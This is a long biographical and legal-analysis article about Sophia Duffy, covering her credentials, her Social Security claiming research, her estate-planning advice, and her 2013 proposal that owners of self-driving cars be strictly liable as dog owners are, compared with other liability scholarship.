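# Sophia Duffy: career, research and writing on liability for automated systems

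## Education, bar admission and posts at The American College

Sophia Duffy is a Pennsylvania lawyer and accountant. She teaches estate planning, small business planning and taxation at The American College of Financial Services, a nonprofit college for people who work in finance.

Duffy comes up in debates about liability for AI mainly because of *Sit, Stay, Drive* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2013), which proposed that the owner of a self-driving car should be liable for a crash much as a dog's owner is liable for a bite. American law on car accidents depends mostly on what the driver did, so it is awkward to apply when the car drives itself. Public Citizen, a consumer group, reprinted the abstract in a post on its law blog, *Liability for self-driving car crashes*, and acknowledged that none of the blog's earlier posts on driverless cars had addressed the question. Duffy has since written about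 robo-advisors (software that gives investment advice from a client's answers with little or no human involvement) and about AI in life insurance underwriting, the insurer's assessment of an applicant's risk. Those subjects are closer to her work at the College, which trains people who sell insurance and advise on investments.

### Degrees and licences

Duffy earned a bachelor's degree in accounting from Rutgers University in New Jersey and a Juris Doctor, the usual professional degree for American lawyers, from Temple University's Beasley School of Law in Philadelphia. Her faculty biography at The American College of Financial Services lists both degrees without years. To practise law, a graduate must also gain admission to a state bar.

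Duffy was admitted to the Pennsylvania bar on 26 October 2012, according to the Pennsylvania Disciplinary Board, which lists her licence as active, with no pending proceedings or disciplinary history. Admission allows her to advise clients on Pennsylvania law, draw up their wills and trusts, and represent them in the state's courts. She had been a Pennsylvania lawyer for little more than a year, at most, when the self-driving car article came out, so she was not a veteran accident litigator at the time.

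Duffy declares on the same register that she has professional liability insurance, either herself or through her firm, of at least $100,000 per occurrence and $300,000 a year in total. Under Pennsylvania's conduct rules, a lawyer in private practice with less cover than this must tell clients.

She is also a certified public accountant. This requires a state licence, for which candidates must pass a national examination and complete supervised experience. Only a licensed accountant may sign an audit opinion on a company's accounts. Her faculty biography does not list the state that issued her accounting licence.

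Her remaining credential is Accredited Estate Planner (AEP), which the National Association of Estate Planners & Councils awards to lawyers, accountants, insurance specialists and others with experience in estate work. It gives her no additional legal powers, but it shows clients and colleagues that she specialises in the field. It is unclear when she earned it. The College put only "JD, CPA" after her name in *Planning and Protecting Your Small Business* (2021), a podcast announcement, but included the AEP in *Sophia Duffy Discusses Planning for Incapacity* (2023), a short notice about a magazine column. She may have earned it in between, or the first announcement may have omitted it.

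### The College and her posts there

Solomon Huebner, a professor at the Wharton School in Philadelphia, founded the College in 1927 as The American College of Life Underwriters. He wanted life insurance agents to have something like a university education in their trade. The College later expanded into retirement income, tax, charitable giving and planning for people with special needs, and it now teaches online from headquarters in King of Prussia, outside Philadelphia. It grants master's degrees but is best known for professional designations, the letters financial advisors can put after their names once they pass a set of courses. In its 2026 press release *The College Marks One Year of the TPCP® Designation*, the College describes itself as the country's largest nonprofit accredited institution devoted to financial services professionals and says that nearly one in five advisors or agents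 are alumni.

Duffy is an academic who publishes on liability but does not teach at a law school. Her professorship is in business planning, which here means advising small-business owners on how to set up their firms, limit the tax on them, and eventually sell them or hand them on.

The earliest dated title for her is in the podcast announcement of October 2021, where the College calls her an associate professor of business planning. In the notice of December 2023, it calls her an assistant professor, which is a lower rank in American academia. If both titles were correct, the College would have demoted her and later promoted her again, but it is much more likely that one is a mistake. She has either been an associate professor since at least October 2021, if the later notice is wrong, or was promoted after December 2023, if the earlier one is.

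The year Duffy joined the College is even harder to establish. Her faculty biography doesn't give a starting year or list any earlier ranks. The 2021 announcement presents her as a returning guest on the College's podcast, which suggests that she was already a familiar figure there, but it gives no year. The College's biographies also don't state what post she held in 2013, when *Sit, Stay, Drive* appeared. The bar register lists the College as her employer, but that entry describes her present position and doesn't show where she worked in 2013.

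In May 2026 The American College of Financial Services' directory, *Meet Our Faculty*, listed Duffy as associate professor of business planning, director of the Tax Planning Certified Professional program, and holder of the Charles E. Drimal Estate Planning Professorship. The College still listed her under all three titles in July.

The Drimal professorship is an endowed post. ThinkAdvisor's *memorializing a strong believer in education* (2005) reported the $500,000 gift behind it, which combined donations from people at the Penn Mutual Life Insurance Company with a match from the company. Charles Drimal, who had recently died, had run a major Penn Mutual office in New York City. The donors wanted advanced estate planning courses for professionals with three to five years of experience in financial services. That purpose fits Duffy's field better than the words "business planning" in her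 main title. The directory gives no date for her appointment to the chair.

### What she teaches, and to whom

Duffy teaches undergraduate and graduate classes. Estate planning, small business planning and taxation tend to come up together in practice. For example, a baker who wants to retire and leave the shop to one of two children has to think about the legal form of the business, the tax on a sale or gift, and what the other child will get. In the 2021 podcast, aimed at a general audience of advisors, Duffy and the hosts, Michael Finke and David Blanchett, discussed the risks and rewards of starting a small business and how to protect it from legal and financial trouble.

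Her most visible job at the College now is the tax planning program. According to the College's *Celebrating the First Tax Planning Certified Professionals®* (2025), it announced the program in June 2024, opened enrolment that November and launched the courses in January 2025. Financial Planning's *Tax-planning certification rolling out as wealth and tax divide narrows* reported that more than 1,600 advisors had registered soon after the announcement, and it named Duffy, an "estate and small business lawyer", among the experts taking part. Enrolment was still months away, so those registrations can only have been expressions of interest. By May 2025 the College counted 800 enrolled students and 26 who had finished. By February 2026 more than 330 people held the designation and another 1,200 were studying for it, which the College describes as the fastest growth of any specialty designation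 in its history.

The May 2025 article is also the first dated one to call Duffy the program's director. On the program's page, *Tax Planning Certified Professional®*, the College does not explain what the director does and gives more prominence to Jeffrey Levine, a professor of practice who presents the overview and holds online office hours for students.

The program consists of three online courses, which students take at their own pace:

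- The first covers tax while a client is building up savings.
- The second covers tax while the client is living off them, including the order in which to draw on different accounts.
- The third covers the end of life and special situations, and is the nearest to Duffy's own specialism. One of its topics is the "step-up in basis", a rule under which an heir who sells an inherited asset generally owes income tax only on the gain since the owner's death. Shares that cost $10,000 and were worth $100,000 at death can therefore pass to a daughter who sells them at once and owes nothing on the $90,000 gain.

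Each course takes roughly 25 to 35 hours, so the whole program takes about 100 hours at most, not counting the exams. Candidates need a final grade of 70% in every course and three years of experience in financial planning, but no university degree. An AI tool called SPARK, which draws on the College's course content and research, answers students' questions. The program is professional training for people who already work, and its standing depends on the College's reputation. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, lists the requirements in its credentials database under *Tax Planning Certified Professional (TPCP)*, with a notice that it does not approve or endorse any designation.

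Duffy's public remarks about the program mostly concern its usefulness to advisors, but one touches on liability. In the February 2026 press release, she distinguishes tax planning from tax advice. She says planning considers how tax affects a client over a lifetime, and that an advisor can do it without breaching "compliance restrictions on tax advice". Many financial firms forbid their advisors to give tax advice, partly because the firm could have to pay if the advice is wrong. It will not always be obvious whether a given conversation counts as planning, and the press release does not address this.

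### Legal practice

Duffy also practises law. Her author biography in Financial Planning describes her as an estate planning attorney with Winter & Duffy Law in Pennsylvania, but does not mention when she began there or how she divides her time between the firm and the College. The bar register lists only the College as her employer, which is consistent with her having a small practice alongside her academic post, as many professors do. Her insurance declaration is also consistent with this arrangement but does not prove it.

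Lawyers in this field draft wills and trusts, as well as powers of attorney, which authorise one person to act for another. Her 2023 magazine column comparing living trusts with powers of attorney drew directly on that kind of work. Neither the College's biography nor the magazine's mentions any practice in accident or defective-product cases, so her ideas about self-driving cars seem to have come from scholarship rather than casework.

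### Negligence, strict liability and fiduciary duty

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the other party owed them a duty of care and did less than a reasonable person would have done, and that this caused the harm. For example, a driver is negligent if she hears her brakes grinding for two months, does nothing, and runs into the car in front at a red light. If the brakes had failed without warning a week after a proper service, she would probably not be legally at fault, and the driver in front would have to seek compensation elsewhere. This kind of fault can still arise when no human is driving. *Addressing Manufacturers’ Liability in Accidents Caused by Self-Driving Cars*, a student law review article, considers a fully autonomous car that runs into a wall, and treats a failure to maintain the car properly as possible negligence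 by its passenger.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. If the handle of a new kettle snaps off and boiling water scalds the person holding it, the manufacturer may have to pay even if it inspected every kettle. The injured person must prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn. Doskoch (2023), in *Your Honor, the Car Crashed Itself*, describes this as the standard rule for manufacturers of defective products. The rule is strictest when a single item was made incorrectly. When the complaint is that the whole design was dangerous, many American courts ask whether a safer design was reasonably available, which is closer to a negligence test.

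A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in another person's interest. It usually arises because one person controls something that belongs to or is meant for someone else. An uncle who manages a trust fund for his niece owes her this duty. If the trust owns a house, he may not sell it to himself, even at a price he thinks is fair, unless the trust document, a court or the niece (once she is of age and knows the facts) has allowed it. If he does so anyway and later resells it at a profit, a court can make him hand the profit over to the trust. The niece does not have to show that he was careless or that the trust lost money on the first sale.

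## Research on Social Security, ageing investors and estate planning

Duffy won a prize in 2022 for research on when high-earning women should start drawing Social Security, the American public pension. Workers fund it through a payroll tax and can claim a monthly benefit from age 62. The longer they wait, up to age 70, the more they get each month for life. The benefit also rises with prices.

*The Value of Delayed Social Security Claiming for Higher-Earning Women* appeared in the Journal of Financial Service Professionals in September 2021. Duffy is the first-named author, followed by Michael Finke, a professor of wealth management at the College, and David Blanchett, a retirement researcher then moving from Morningstar to PGIM. The study won first place in the Kenneth Black Jr. Journal Author Award, according to *Kenneth Black Jr., Journal Author Award Past Recipients*, published by NAIFA,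 a trade association for insurance agents and financial advisors. Most of the other winners are practical guides for advisors on topics such as trusts and health benefits, so the award is more a professional prize than an academic one.

### What waiting is worth

For anyone born in 1960 or later, the full retirement age is 67. In ThinkAdvisor's *Why Delayed Social Security Claiming Is More Valuable Than Ever* (2021), Finke wrote that the benefit grows by 5% of the full amount for each of the first two years of waiting past 62, by 6⅔% for each of the next three, and by 8% for each year after 67. The benefit therefore rises from 70% of the full amount for someone who claims at 62 to 124% for someone who waits until 70.

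A woman whose full benefit is $3,000 a month would get $2,100 if she claimed at 62 and $3,720 if she waited until 70. By waiting, she gives up 96 payments of $2,100, or $201,600, in exchange for an extra $1,620 a month from 70 onwards. She makes up the difference in a little over 124 months, at about age 80 and 4 months. Waiting leaves her $104,400 behind if she dies at 75 and $187,200 ahead if she lives to 90.

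This leaves out inflation, which matters little because the benefit rises with prices, and interest, which matters more. If the savings she lives on while waiting would have earned 2% a year above inflation, she doesn't break even until she is nearly 83. Kiplinger's *I'm a Wealth Adviser* puts the typical break-even point in the early 80s.

The formula is supposed to be actuarially fair, meaning that an average person should get about the same total value no matter when she claims. Finke argued that it is generous to the typical client of a financial advisor, who has a high income and will probably live longer than average. It is even more generous to women, who get the same percentage increases as men but have more years to collect them.

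### How the authors valued it, and what they found

Duffy, Finke and Blanchett estimated the present value of the benefits, or what the future payments are worth as a lump sum today, rather than relying on a break-even age. Finke explained the method in *How Claiming Social Security Early Destroys Client Wealth* (Advisor Perspectives, 2021). An insurer would price an annuity, a contract that pays an income for life, in the same way, by multiplying each future payment by the chance that the person will be alive to receive it and then discounting it at a suitable interest rate.

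They used the rates on TIPS, US government bonds that protect against inflation. In June 2021 the 20-year rate was -0.38%, so an inflation-protected payment of $2,000 due in 20 years was worth $2,158. A healthy 65-year-old woman had a 74% chance of living to collect it, which reduced its value to $1,597.

The model worker was born in 1960 and earned $100,000 a year on average. For healthy people the authors used a Society of Actuaries mortality table based on people who buy annuities, and for people in average health a table from the Social Security Administration. The gains from claiming at 70 instead of 62 were:

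| | Average health | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | $132,202 | about $180,000 |
| Man | $87,926 | $154,821 |

The two figures for men come from Finke's ThinkAdvisor article, and the $132,202 figure comes from his Advisor Perspectives article. The $180,000 figure comes from a report in the trade magazine Financial Advisor on a talk Duffy gave at the magazine's Invest in Women conference. The talk was probably in 2021 or later, because it presented the study's results.

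The gains from waiting are large, but they depend heavily on the interest rate. At negative real rates, money in the distant future is worth more than the same money now, which favours waiting. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with TIPS yields up to two percentage points higher, and Finke reported that waiting until 70 was still advantageous. The highest real rate tested for a 20-year payment was about 1.6%. *Two Decades of Social Security Claiming*, a journal article on the same decision, offers some independent support. It says that delay has become advantageous for many people, and that the decision will remain a high-stakes one for most even if real rates stay at their new, higher level.

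Finke pointed out that the 8% increase for waiting another year is a better deal at 68 than at 70, because more years remain in which to receive it. This may be why Duffy told the conference that women would do best to wait until 70 "or even 68".

### Checking the report of the talk

Financial Advisor's figure of $132,000 for a woman in average health matches the study. The figure of $180,000 for a healthy, wealthy woman is also plausible. It is higher than the healthy man's gain, as expected, and good health adds less to a woman's gain than to a man's, which is consistent with Finke's remark that longevity varies more among men.

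Other details in the magazine are less reliable. It describes the $132,000 as more than twice the gain for a man of average health, but it is only one and a half times his $87,926. The comparison was probably meant for the healthy woman's $180,000, which is just over twice his gain. The magazine also says healthy people benefit from "delayed claiming at age 72". That must be a slip for 70, since the benefit stops growing then and anyone who waits longer gives up payments.

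The report's other odd number, 2026 as the year the trust fund runs out, also appears in Finke's ThinkAdvisor article, so it was not the reporter's mistake. Finke wrote that benefits could then fall by as much as 21%, though he thought this unlikely. TIAA's *Patience is (sometimes) a virtue when it comes to claiming Social Security* dates the projected shortfall to 2033. With the 21% cut, the healthy man's gain from waiting drops by about 35%, from $154,821 to $100,721. It falls by more than 21% presumably because someone who claims at 62 collects a few years of full payments before the cut.

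A later cut would slightly weaken the case for waiting. If the woman in the example was born in 1960 and claimed at 62, she would collect 11 years of full payments before a cut in 2033, compared with four before a cut in 2026. The later date would reduce her gain from waiting by about $9,000, before discounting, which is too little to change the conclusion.

Duffy also told the conference that more than two-thirds of people want to claim at 62, which seems inconsistent with later evidence. *Let’s Stop Shaming the Claiming* (Plan Sponsor Institute, 2025) cites a Schroders survey in which 44% of people who had not yet retired planned to claim before 67, and 10% planned to wait until 70. The share who actually claim at 62 has been falling, according to Retirement Revised's *Delayed Social Security claiming*.

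### Married couples and survivor benefits

In her talk, Duffy described Social Security as "also a death benefit". When one spouse dies, the survivor can generally keep the larger of the couple's two benefits but loses the smaller. This strengthens the case for the spouse with the larger benefit to delay claiming and weakens it for the other.

Suppose a husband's full benefit is $3,000 a month and his wife's is $1,800. If he waits from 67 to 70, his benefit rises to $3,720. If he then dies, his widow gets $3,720 a month instead of $3,000, provided she has reached her own full retirement age. The increase lasts as long as either of them is alive. If she waits from 67 to 70, she gives up $64,800 for an extra $432 a month, and needs to collect it until she is 82 and a half to break even. But her increase stops as soon as either of them dies, because the survivor receives only the husband's benefit.

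Dushi, Friedberg and Webb (2024), in *Which Households Benefit from Delayed Claiming?*, point out that a wife's survivor benefit depends on when her husband claimed, not on when she did, so the best plan may be for him to wait and for her to claim early. Goda and Morrill (2022), in *How should women think about Social Security decisions?*, likewise find the case for delay strongest for the higher earner.

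Duffy told the conference that couples should delay the higher earner's claim for as long as possible, and until 70 if the higher earner is the woman. Finke said that the wife earns more in about 30% of married couples. In those couples, the wife has both reasons to wait, since she will probably live a long time and her benefit is the one that will continue after either spouse dies.

Duffy added that the strategy works only if both partners are generally healthy. This seems too cautious, because in the example the husband's wait pays off if either of them lives well into their 80s. A man in poor health with a healthy wife may still have good reason to delay.

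### When waiting is a mistake

Duffy (2023) gave a shorter version of her advice for the general public in *Smart Social Security Strategies for Women*, a post on the Social Security Administration's blog. She wrote that delaying benefits makes sense for women in good health who have other income, such as a workplace pension account, and that claiming earlier may make sense for those in poor health. She also wrote that if "neither" spouse can delay, the lower earner should claim first. She presumably meant couples who cannot *both* delay, since if neither spouse could delay, they would have no choice about who claims first.

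Health is the more difficult condition, because people are bad at predicting how long they will live. Blanchett looked at 61-year-olds in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running University of Michigan survey, and Finke reported the results in Advisor Perspectives. Of those who said they had no chance of living to 75, 61% reached that age. But respondents were fairly good judges of their own health. Of those who called it excellent, 88% reached 75, against 40% of those who called it poor. An advisor therefore learns more by asking a client how healthy she is than by asking how long she expects to live. An average gain of $132,202 is irrelevant to a client whose health really is poor, because she will most likely die before breaking even. She should probably claim early unless a spouse would inherit the higher benefit.

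ThinkAdvisor (2025) interviewed K. Jeremy Ko, whose paper found that personalised lifespan estimates can improve Social Security claiming strategies by an average of $9,000 for women and $12,000 for men.

Savings matter because the woman in the example needs something to live on between 62 and 70. Replacing the $2,100 a month she could have claimed would take $201,600 over those eight years, and spending $3,720 a month from age 62 would take $357,120. Duffy acknowledged in her talk that clients would need money to cover this period, and said that affluent clients would have it. That is true of the women she studied. But a woman who loses her job at 62 with $50,000 in savings will probably have to claim, however long she expects to live, unless she can find more work.

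### Ageing investors and incapacity

Duffy has also published on the "Vulnerability of Aging Investors", according to her faculty profile at The American College of Financial Services. The profile does not include a title, date or findings for this research.

In *Incapacity Planning*, a late 2023 column in Financial Advisor, Duffy discussed what happens when clients can no longer manage their own money. She recommended a revocable living trust, in which a person puts assets into a trust but can still use them, change the trust's terms or cancel it. The trust document names a co-trustee who takes over if that person loses capacity.

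For example, a widow might put her house and investments into a trust and name her daughter as co-trustee. If the widow develops dementia, the daughter can immediately pay the bills from the trust, following her mother's instructions. The difficulty is deciding when the daughter may step in. Duffy noted that trusts commonly require a medical professional to confirm the incapacity, but people in cognitive decline often resist seeing one, especially if they suspect their independence is at stake. She called the wording of this provision critical but did not suggest an alternative.

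Duffy thought clients should have a power of attorney as well, because a trustee controls only what is in the trust. With a power of attorney, the daughter could deal with her mother's other assets and sign documents for her. She advised giving the document to banks and other institutions early, since most want to review and approve it before acting on it.

Some families add a relative as joint owner of an older person's account. Duffy warned against this because a joint owner has no fiduciary duty to use the money for the older person's benefit, while a trustee or an agent under a power of attorney does. Her warning is useful for vulnerable clients because this shortcut is inexpensive and looks harmless.

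She also argued, less convincingly, that a trust protects against identity theft because it has its own taxpayer number. Many revocable trusts use the owner's Social Security number while the owner is alive, so they would not offer this protection. The column gives a practitioner's guidance and has no new data on how often trusts prevent abuse.

### Tax and employee benefits

Duffy directs a tax program, but no separate study or article by her has come to light on tax or on employee benefits, even though the latter was the subject of her first post at the College. InsuranceNewsNet's *The American College Welcomes Sophia Duffy, JD, Assistant Professor Of Employee Benefits* announced her appointment on 7 November 2012, less than two weeks after she joined the Pennsylvania bar. She had previously worked as a senior auditor. Larry Barton, then the College's president, said she would add to its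 expertise in accounting and business valuation.

The announcement gives the date she joined the College, which her faculty biography omits. She was already there when *Sit, Stay, Drive* came out in 2013. Her earliest dated work on retirement and estates is the Social Security study from 2021.

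## The 2013 proposal to hold owners of self-driving cars liable as dog owners are

*Sit, Stay, Drive* appeared in Southern Methodist University's Science and Technology Law Review eight years before Duffy's Social Security study, so the study can't have led her to the subject. Her first post at the College, in employee benefits, has no obvious connection with car crashes either. She may have come to the subject through estate law, since estate lawyers constantly deal with personal property and who owns it, and the article's argument depends on both, but this is only a guess.

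Her co-author was Jamie Patrick Hopkins. The journal's citation record lists both names without posts or employers, so it doesn't show how the two came to work together.

They thought the subject mattered, according to their abstract, because they expected self-driving cars to be common "in the very near future" and nobody had settled who would pay when the cars crashed. They also expected the cars to bring safer roads, more productive journeys, lower fuel use and less congestion. They wrote this before the first road tests of Google's fully driverless prototype, which Sellwood (2017), in *The Road to Autonomy*, dates to January 2015.

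### The argument

The abstract, as Public Citizen reprinted it, starts with the gap that accident law leaves by focusing on the driver. Duffy and Hopkins then looked at the law on computers and found that it depends on what the operator did. The few rules on computers that act by themselves covered only commercial transactions, so they might settle whether an order placed by software binds the company that runs it, but not who pays for damage to a car.

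They then compared self-driving cars to dogs. In law, dogs and computers are both chattels, or movable personal property. Most chattels do nothing until somebody uses them, but a dog or a self-driving car can act on its own, and can injure people or damage property without its owner doing anything.

American law deals with dog bites in two main ways. Under the common-law one-bite rule, the owner is strictly liable only if he knew or should have known that the dog was dangerous. If a spaniel that has never shown signs of being dangerous bites a postman, the postman has to prove the owner was careless or pay his own medical bills. If the dog bites again, the owner is strictly liable because the first bite warned him of the danger. Many states have replaced this rule with statutes that make the owner strictly liable from the first bite.

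Duffy and Hopkins preferred the statutes. William Mattar, a law firm that represents people injured in car accidents, quotes their article in a blog post. According to the firm, they traced the development of dog law across jurisdictions and found a preference for strict liability over the one-bite rule. They called strict liability "an effective method of assessing liability for autonomous creatures" and thought it would work equally well for cars. They also pointed out that dogs and cars both serve people, dogs as companions and as helpers to disabled people, hunters and the police, and cars as transport.

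They concluded that the owner of an autonomous car should be strictly liable for the harm it does. They believed this would be fair and wouldn't hold back what they called a "marvelous technology".

### An empty car hits a parked one

Suppose Ana's self-driving car drops her at work, sets off home empty and scrapes Ben's parked car. The repair costs $6,000. Ana has serviced her car properly and installed every update.

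If Ben sues Ana for negligence, he'll probably lose, because she did nothing a reasonable owner wouldn't have done. Sellwood considers several other ways in which American law can make an absent owner pay:

- **Negligent entrustment** applies to an owner who lends a car to someone she should know is unfit to drive. Ana had no reason to think her car unfit to drive itself.
- **Permissive-use statutes**, which some states have, make the owner answer for the negligence of a person who drives with her consent. No person was driving.
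- **Respondeat superior** makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence at work. A court could in theory treat the car as Ana's chauffeur.

Sellwood objects that extending either of the last two to self-driving cars would make the owner liable every time the car went out, which amounts to strict liability. This slightly overstates the point, since an employer pays only if the employee was negligent. But that requirement would make no difference to Ben, because a chauffeur who hit a parked car would almost certainly have been careless.

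Ben could also accuse the manufacturer of negligence, and he might not have to find the faulty line of code. Casey (2020) argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that courts can infer fault from the accident itself, under an old rule for accidents that don't normally happen unless someone was careless. The detailed data that modern cars record would help. This approach suits Ben's case unusually well because his own car was standing still.

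Under the one-bite rule, Ana pays only if she knew or should have known that her car was dangerous. Ben would have a claim if, for example, the car had hit her gatepost in March and she had kept sending it out. The rule is awkward to apply to software. Each dog has its own record, but thousands of cars may run the same program. If a stranger's car of the same model hit a parked van last week, it is unclear whether Ana should have known about it, or whether the crash is still relevant if the manufacturer has since sent out an update. These problems are a good reason to prefer the strict version, whether or not the authors had them in mind.

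Under strict liability for owners, Ben only has to show that Ana owned the car and that it did the damage. Her insurer pays the $6,000 and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but Ben can get his car repaired in the meantime.

To use products liability against the manufacturer, Ben would have to prove a defect. That might be fairly simple if a badly fitted sensor on this particular car caused the crash. If the software was at fault, it could be very expensive, and not worth doing for $6,000. Webb (2017), in *Products Liability and Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that proving a safer design was available when the company made the car would take an expert in a field with few of them. Even if the manufacturer fixed the problem with an update the following week, Ben couldn't use the update as evidence in some states.

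Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Webb thinks this test doesn't suit something as complicated as a self-driving car. That may be right for a split-second choice on a motorway, but ordinary consumers surely expect a self-driving car not to hit a parked car.

Webb's own proposal is a "reasonable car" standard, which would compare the car's behaviour with that of other self-driving cars in a similar situation. Ben would do well under this standard if he could get the data. Webb acknowledges that manufacturers might be reluctant to provide it, though courts could order them to, and that comparisons would be unreliable while few self-driving cars were on the road.

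Strict liability for the owner is easily the cheapest and quickest of these rules for Ben, but it is less obvious that Ana should be the one to pay.

### If a robotaxi company owns the car

Suppose instead that Ana had been riding in a robotaxi owned by a company. Under the Duffy and Hopkins rule, she would owe nothing because she was only a passenger, and the company would owe Ben the $6,000.

A negligence claim also becomes more promising, because the company decides how often to service the cars, which streets they use and whether they go out in snow, and it could have made any of those decisions carelessly. The one-bite rule becomes much stricter in practice. A private owner knows about her own car's accidents, but a company with 2,000 cars should know about the accidents of all of them, so only the first accident in the whole fleet would be excused.

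Products liability depends on who wrote the software. If the robotaxi company did, it is both the owner and the software's maker, so its insurer has no separate software company to pursue. If the company bought the cars complete, it may still have a claim against the manufacturer, and unlike Ben, it can afford the experts.

The dog-owner rule is also arguably easier to justify for a commercial robotaxi fleet than for an individual with one car. Sellwood argues that employers pay for their employees' accidents partly because employers have more money, and that a family car, unlike an employee, earns its owner nothing. A robotaxi does earn money, and its owner can spread the cost of accidents across thousands of fares. The company can also take a faulty car, or the whole fleet, off the road.

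### Can the owner do anything about it?

A dog's owner can train it, muzzle it, or keep it behind a fence, but the owner of a self-driving car can't retrain the car and wouldn't learn much from inspecting its code. Making the owner pay therefore won't improve the car's driving. Sellwood points out that strict liability often goes with control, including a pet owner's control over a pet, and that the owner of a fully autonomous car is only a passenger.

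The most serious objection to the proposal seems to be that it puts liability on the owner, who has less control over how the car drives than the manufacturer does. A dog breeder has little influence over a puppy after selling it, but a carmaker can change how a car drives years after the sale by sending it new software.

Owners still have some control over the risk, because they choose which car to buy, whether to maintain it and when to send it out. If insurers charged more for models that crashed more often, buyers would have a reason to avoid those models and manufacturers a reason to improve them. Soh (2021), in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles*, supports a version of this view. He argues that control in tort law means influence over risk, which doesn't require driving, and that consumers share it with manufacturers, software developers and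 fleet operators. But Soh is writing about fault-based liability, and shared control is a weak reason to make the owner pay for everything.

### Should the manufacturer pay instead?

In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) argued that when people's design and programming determine what a machine does, anyone who helped to shape its decisions is potentially responsible. On that view, the machines of the time didn't need a rule borrowed from dog law. But Vladeck thought fully autonomous machines might be different, because they would make important decisions in situations their creators hadn't foreseen, and it might be hard to treat them legally as anyone's agents. This gives some support to Duffy and Hopkins, whose proposal was meant for fully autonomous cars.

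The usual case for products liability is that manufacturers are best placed to prevent defects and can spread the cost of accidents through their prices. The American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety* (2017) calls for strict liability for manufacturers, arguing that people have no control over this kind of crash. The association represents trial lawyers, who would rather sue a carmaker than a motorist, but its argument is reasonable. At least one carmaker, Volvo, promised in 2015 to take full liability for its cars when they were driving themselves, as Hanlon reports in *Self-Driving Cars*.

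Sellwood would hold manufacturers liable for defects but not for every decision a car makes, and cites vaccines as a warning. Lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s drove many companies out of the vaccine business, and prices rose by as much as 2,000% before Congress limited manufacturers' liability in 1986. If something similar happened with self-driving cars, people would keep driving themselves and more of them would die. Duffy and Hopkins also worried about slowing the technology, and their rule would at least keep most claims away from manufacturers at first.

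But buyers would pay whether manufacturers or owners were liable, through the price of the car or through their insurance. The choice of rule changes who has the incentive to make the car safer, and manufacturers can do far more than owners to improve its safety.

### Would people still buy the cars?

Duffy and Hopkins thought strict liability wouldn't hamper the adoption of self-driving cars. Plenty of Americans keep dogs in states with strict statutes, so such liability evidently doesn't deter everyone. But a car buyer could avoid the rule by choosing an ordinary car, and would then be liable only for careless driving, whereas a dog lover has no kind of dog to choose that would be exempt.

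Sellwood expects the extra liability to discourage the average buyer. He cites an estimate by the consultancy KPMG that the cost of an accident could rise from almost $14,000 to about $35,000 by 2040, because the technology in the cars is expensive to repair. Crashes would then have to fall by 60% for the accident cost per car to stay the same. If they fell by 90%, which is the reduction in deaths that Sellwood quotes for self-driving cars, that cost would fall to a quarter of what it was. Strict liability might therefore be quite affordable if the cars are as safe as their supporters hope. If they aren't, it would probably discourage buyers, which may be desirable.

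### Other difficulties

William Mattar questions whether serving humankind is a reason for strict liability, since many products do that. It is a weak reason, because a kettle also serves humankind, and few people think its owner should automatically pay if it scalds a guest. The proposal's stronger argument is that dogs and self-driving cars act by themselves.

McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, criticise the idea that better safety justifies moving all liability from the manufacturer to the owner. Their footnote for this idea is garbled, but its page numbers fit *Sit, Stay, Drive*. They argue that owners would have to fight their insurers, and that both might then have to fight the manufacturer, so victims could wait years for compensation.

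That would be a serious defect if victims had to wait for the last of these disputes, but under a strict rule they shouldn't have to, because Ben's claim against Ana doesn't depend on what was wrong with the software. The United Kingdom has a similar arrangement under a 2018 Act, which Soh notes makes insurers strictly liable for accidents involving automated vehicles. The insurers can still argue with manufacturers, and they are better equipped to do so than Ben is.

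Strict liability is harder to apply to collisions between two moving cars. If Ana's car and another self-driving car run into each other, a simple strict rule makes each owner liable for the other's damage, even if one of the cars drove perfectly. Many dog-bite statutes excuse the owner if the victim provoked the dog. A law for cars would need a similar exception, and deciding which car's driving caused the collision would bring back much of the argument about fault that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

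### Horses, cattle and later citations

In *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, David King argues instead that horses are the best common-law analogy for self-driving cars, better than lifts, autopilots or human beings. Like a horse, a self-driving car perceives its surroundings and may do something dangerous because it misinterprets them. King develops the comparison using several legal doctrines, including product liability and assumption of risk, which concerns people who knowingly accept a danger. *Autonomous vehicles in Canada*, a guide by the law firm Gowling WLG, takes up the analogy but calls it imperfect.

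Horses have one advantage over dogs as an analogy, because they carry people on roads and courts have therefore had to deal with riders and other traffic. But a horse usually has a rider who can pull on the reins, so a loose dog seems at least as close to an empty car driving itself home.

Keating (2024), in *Pouring New Wine into Old Skins*, suggests a form of strict liability similar to the rule for trespassing animals, such as cattle that stray onto a neighbour's land. He reasons that self-driving cars lack moral agency, so someone else must be responsible, but he leaves open who that should be. Duffy and Hopkins had proposed in 2013 that it should be the car's owner.

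In an enthusiastic early notice, Public Citizen told readers that the two authors had "figured it out". Later scholars have mostly cited the article in passing. Westbrook (2017), in *The Google Made Me Do It*, describes it as treating the cars "no differently than a dog", then moves on to criminal law, but his own proposal has something in common with theirs. For traffic offences that require no guilty intent, he would leave liability with the human operator, who could then seek reimbursement through products liability.

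*Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018), a review of government policy, cites the article when noting that only the UK government had yet adapted its liability law. McLachlan and colleagues also cite it for the claim that most current law assumes strict liability based on a human driver's actions. That claim is misleading about American law, under which drivers are mostly liable only if they were negligent, and it goes further than the article's abstract. None of these works tests the dog analogy in detail.

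### American law in 2026

The United States had no special liability system for self-driving cars as of January 2026, according to USC Gould School of Law, where Keating teaches. The school reported that he was working on how existing tort law might apply to them. State statutes on the cars vary, and *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) finds that federal guidance has no legal force and doesn't clearly address liability.

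Ben would therefore have to rely mainly on negligence and products liability. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that these are good enough, and that courts can apply ordinary products liability when a crash results from flawed design, programming or instructions. It also describes a lawsuit against General Motors by a motorcyclist hit by a self-driving test car. The parties disagreed sharply about how much the human safety driver and the automated system had each contributed to the crash. Strict liability for the car's owner would have made that question much less important to the motorcyclist.

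## Later work on automated investment advice and AI in life insurance

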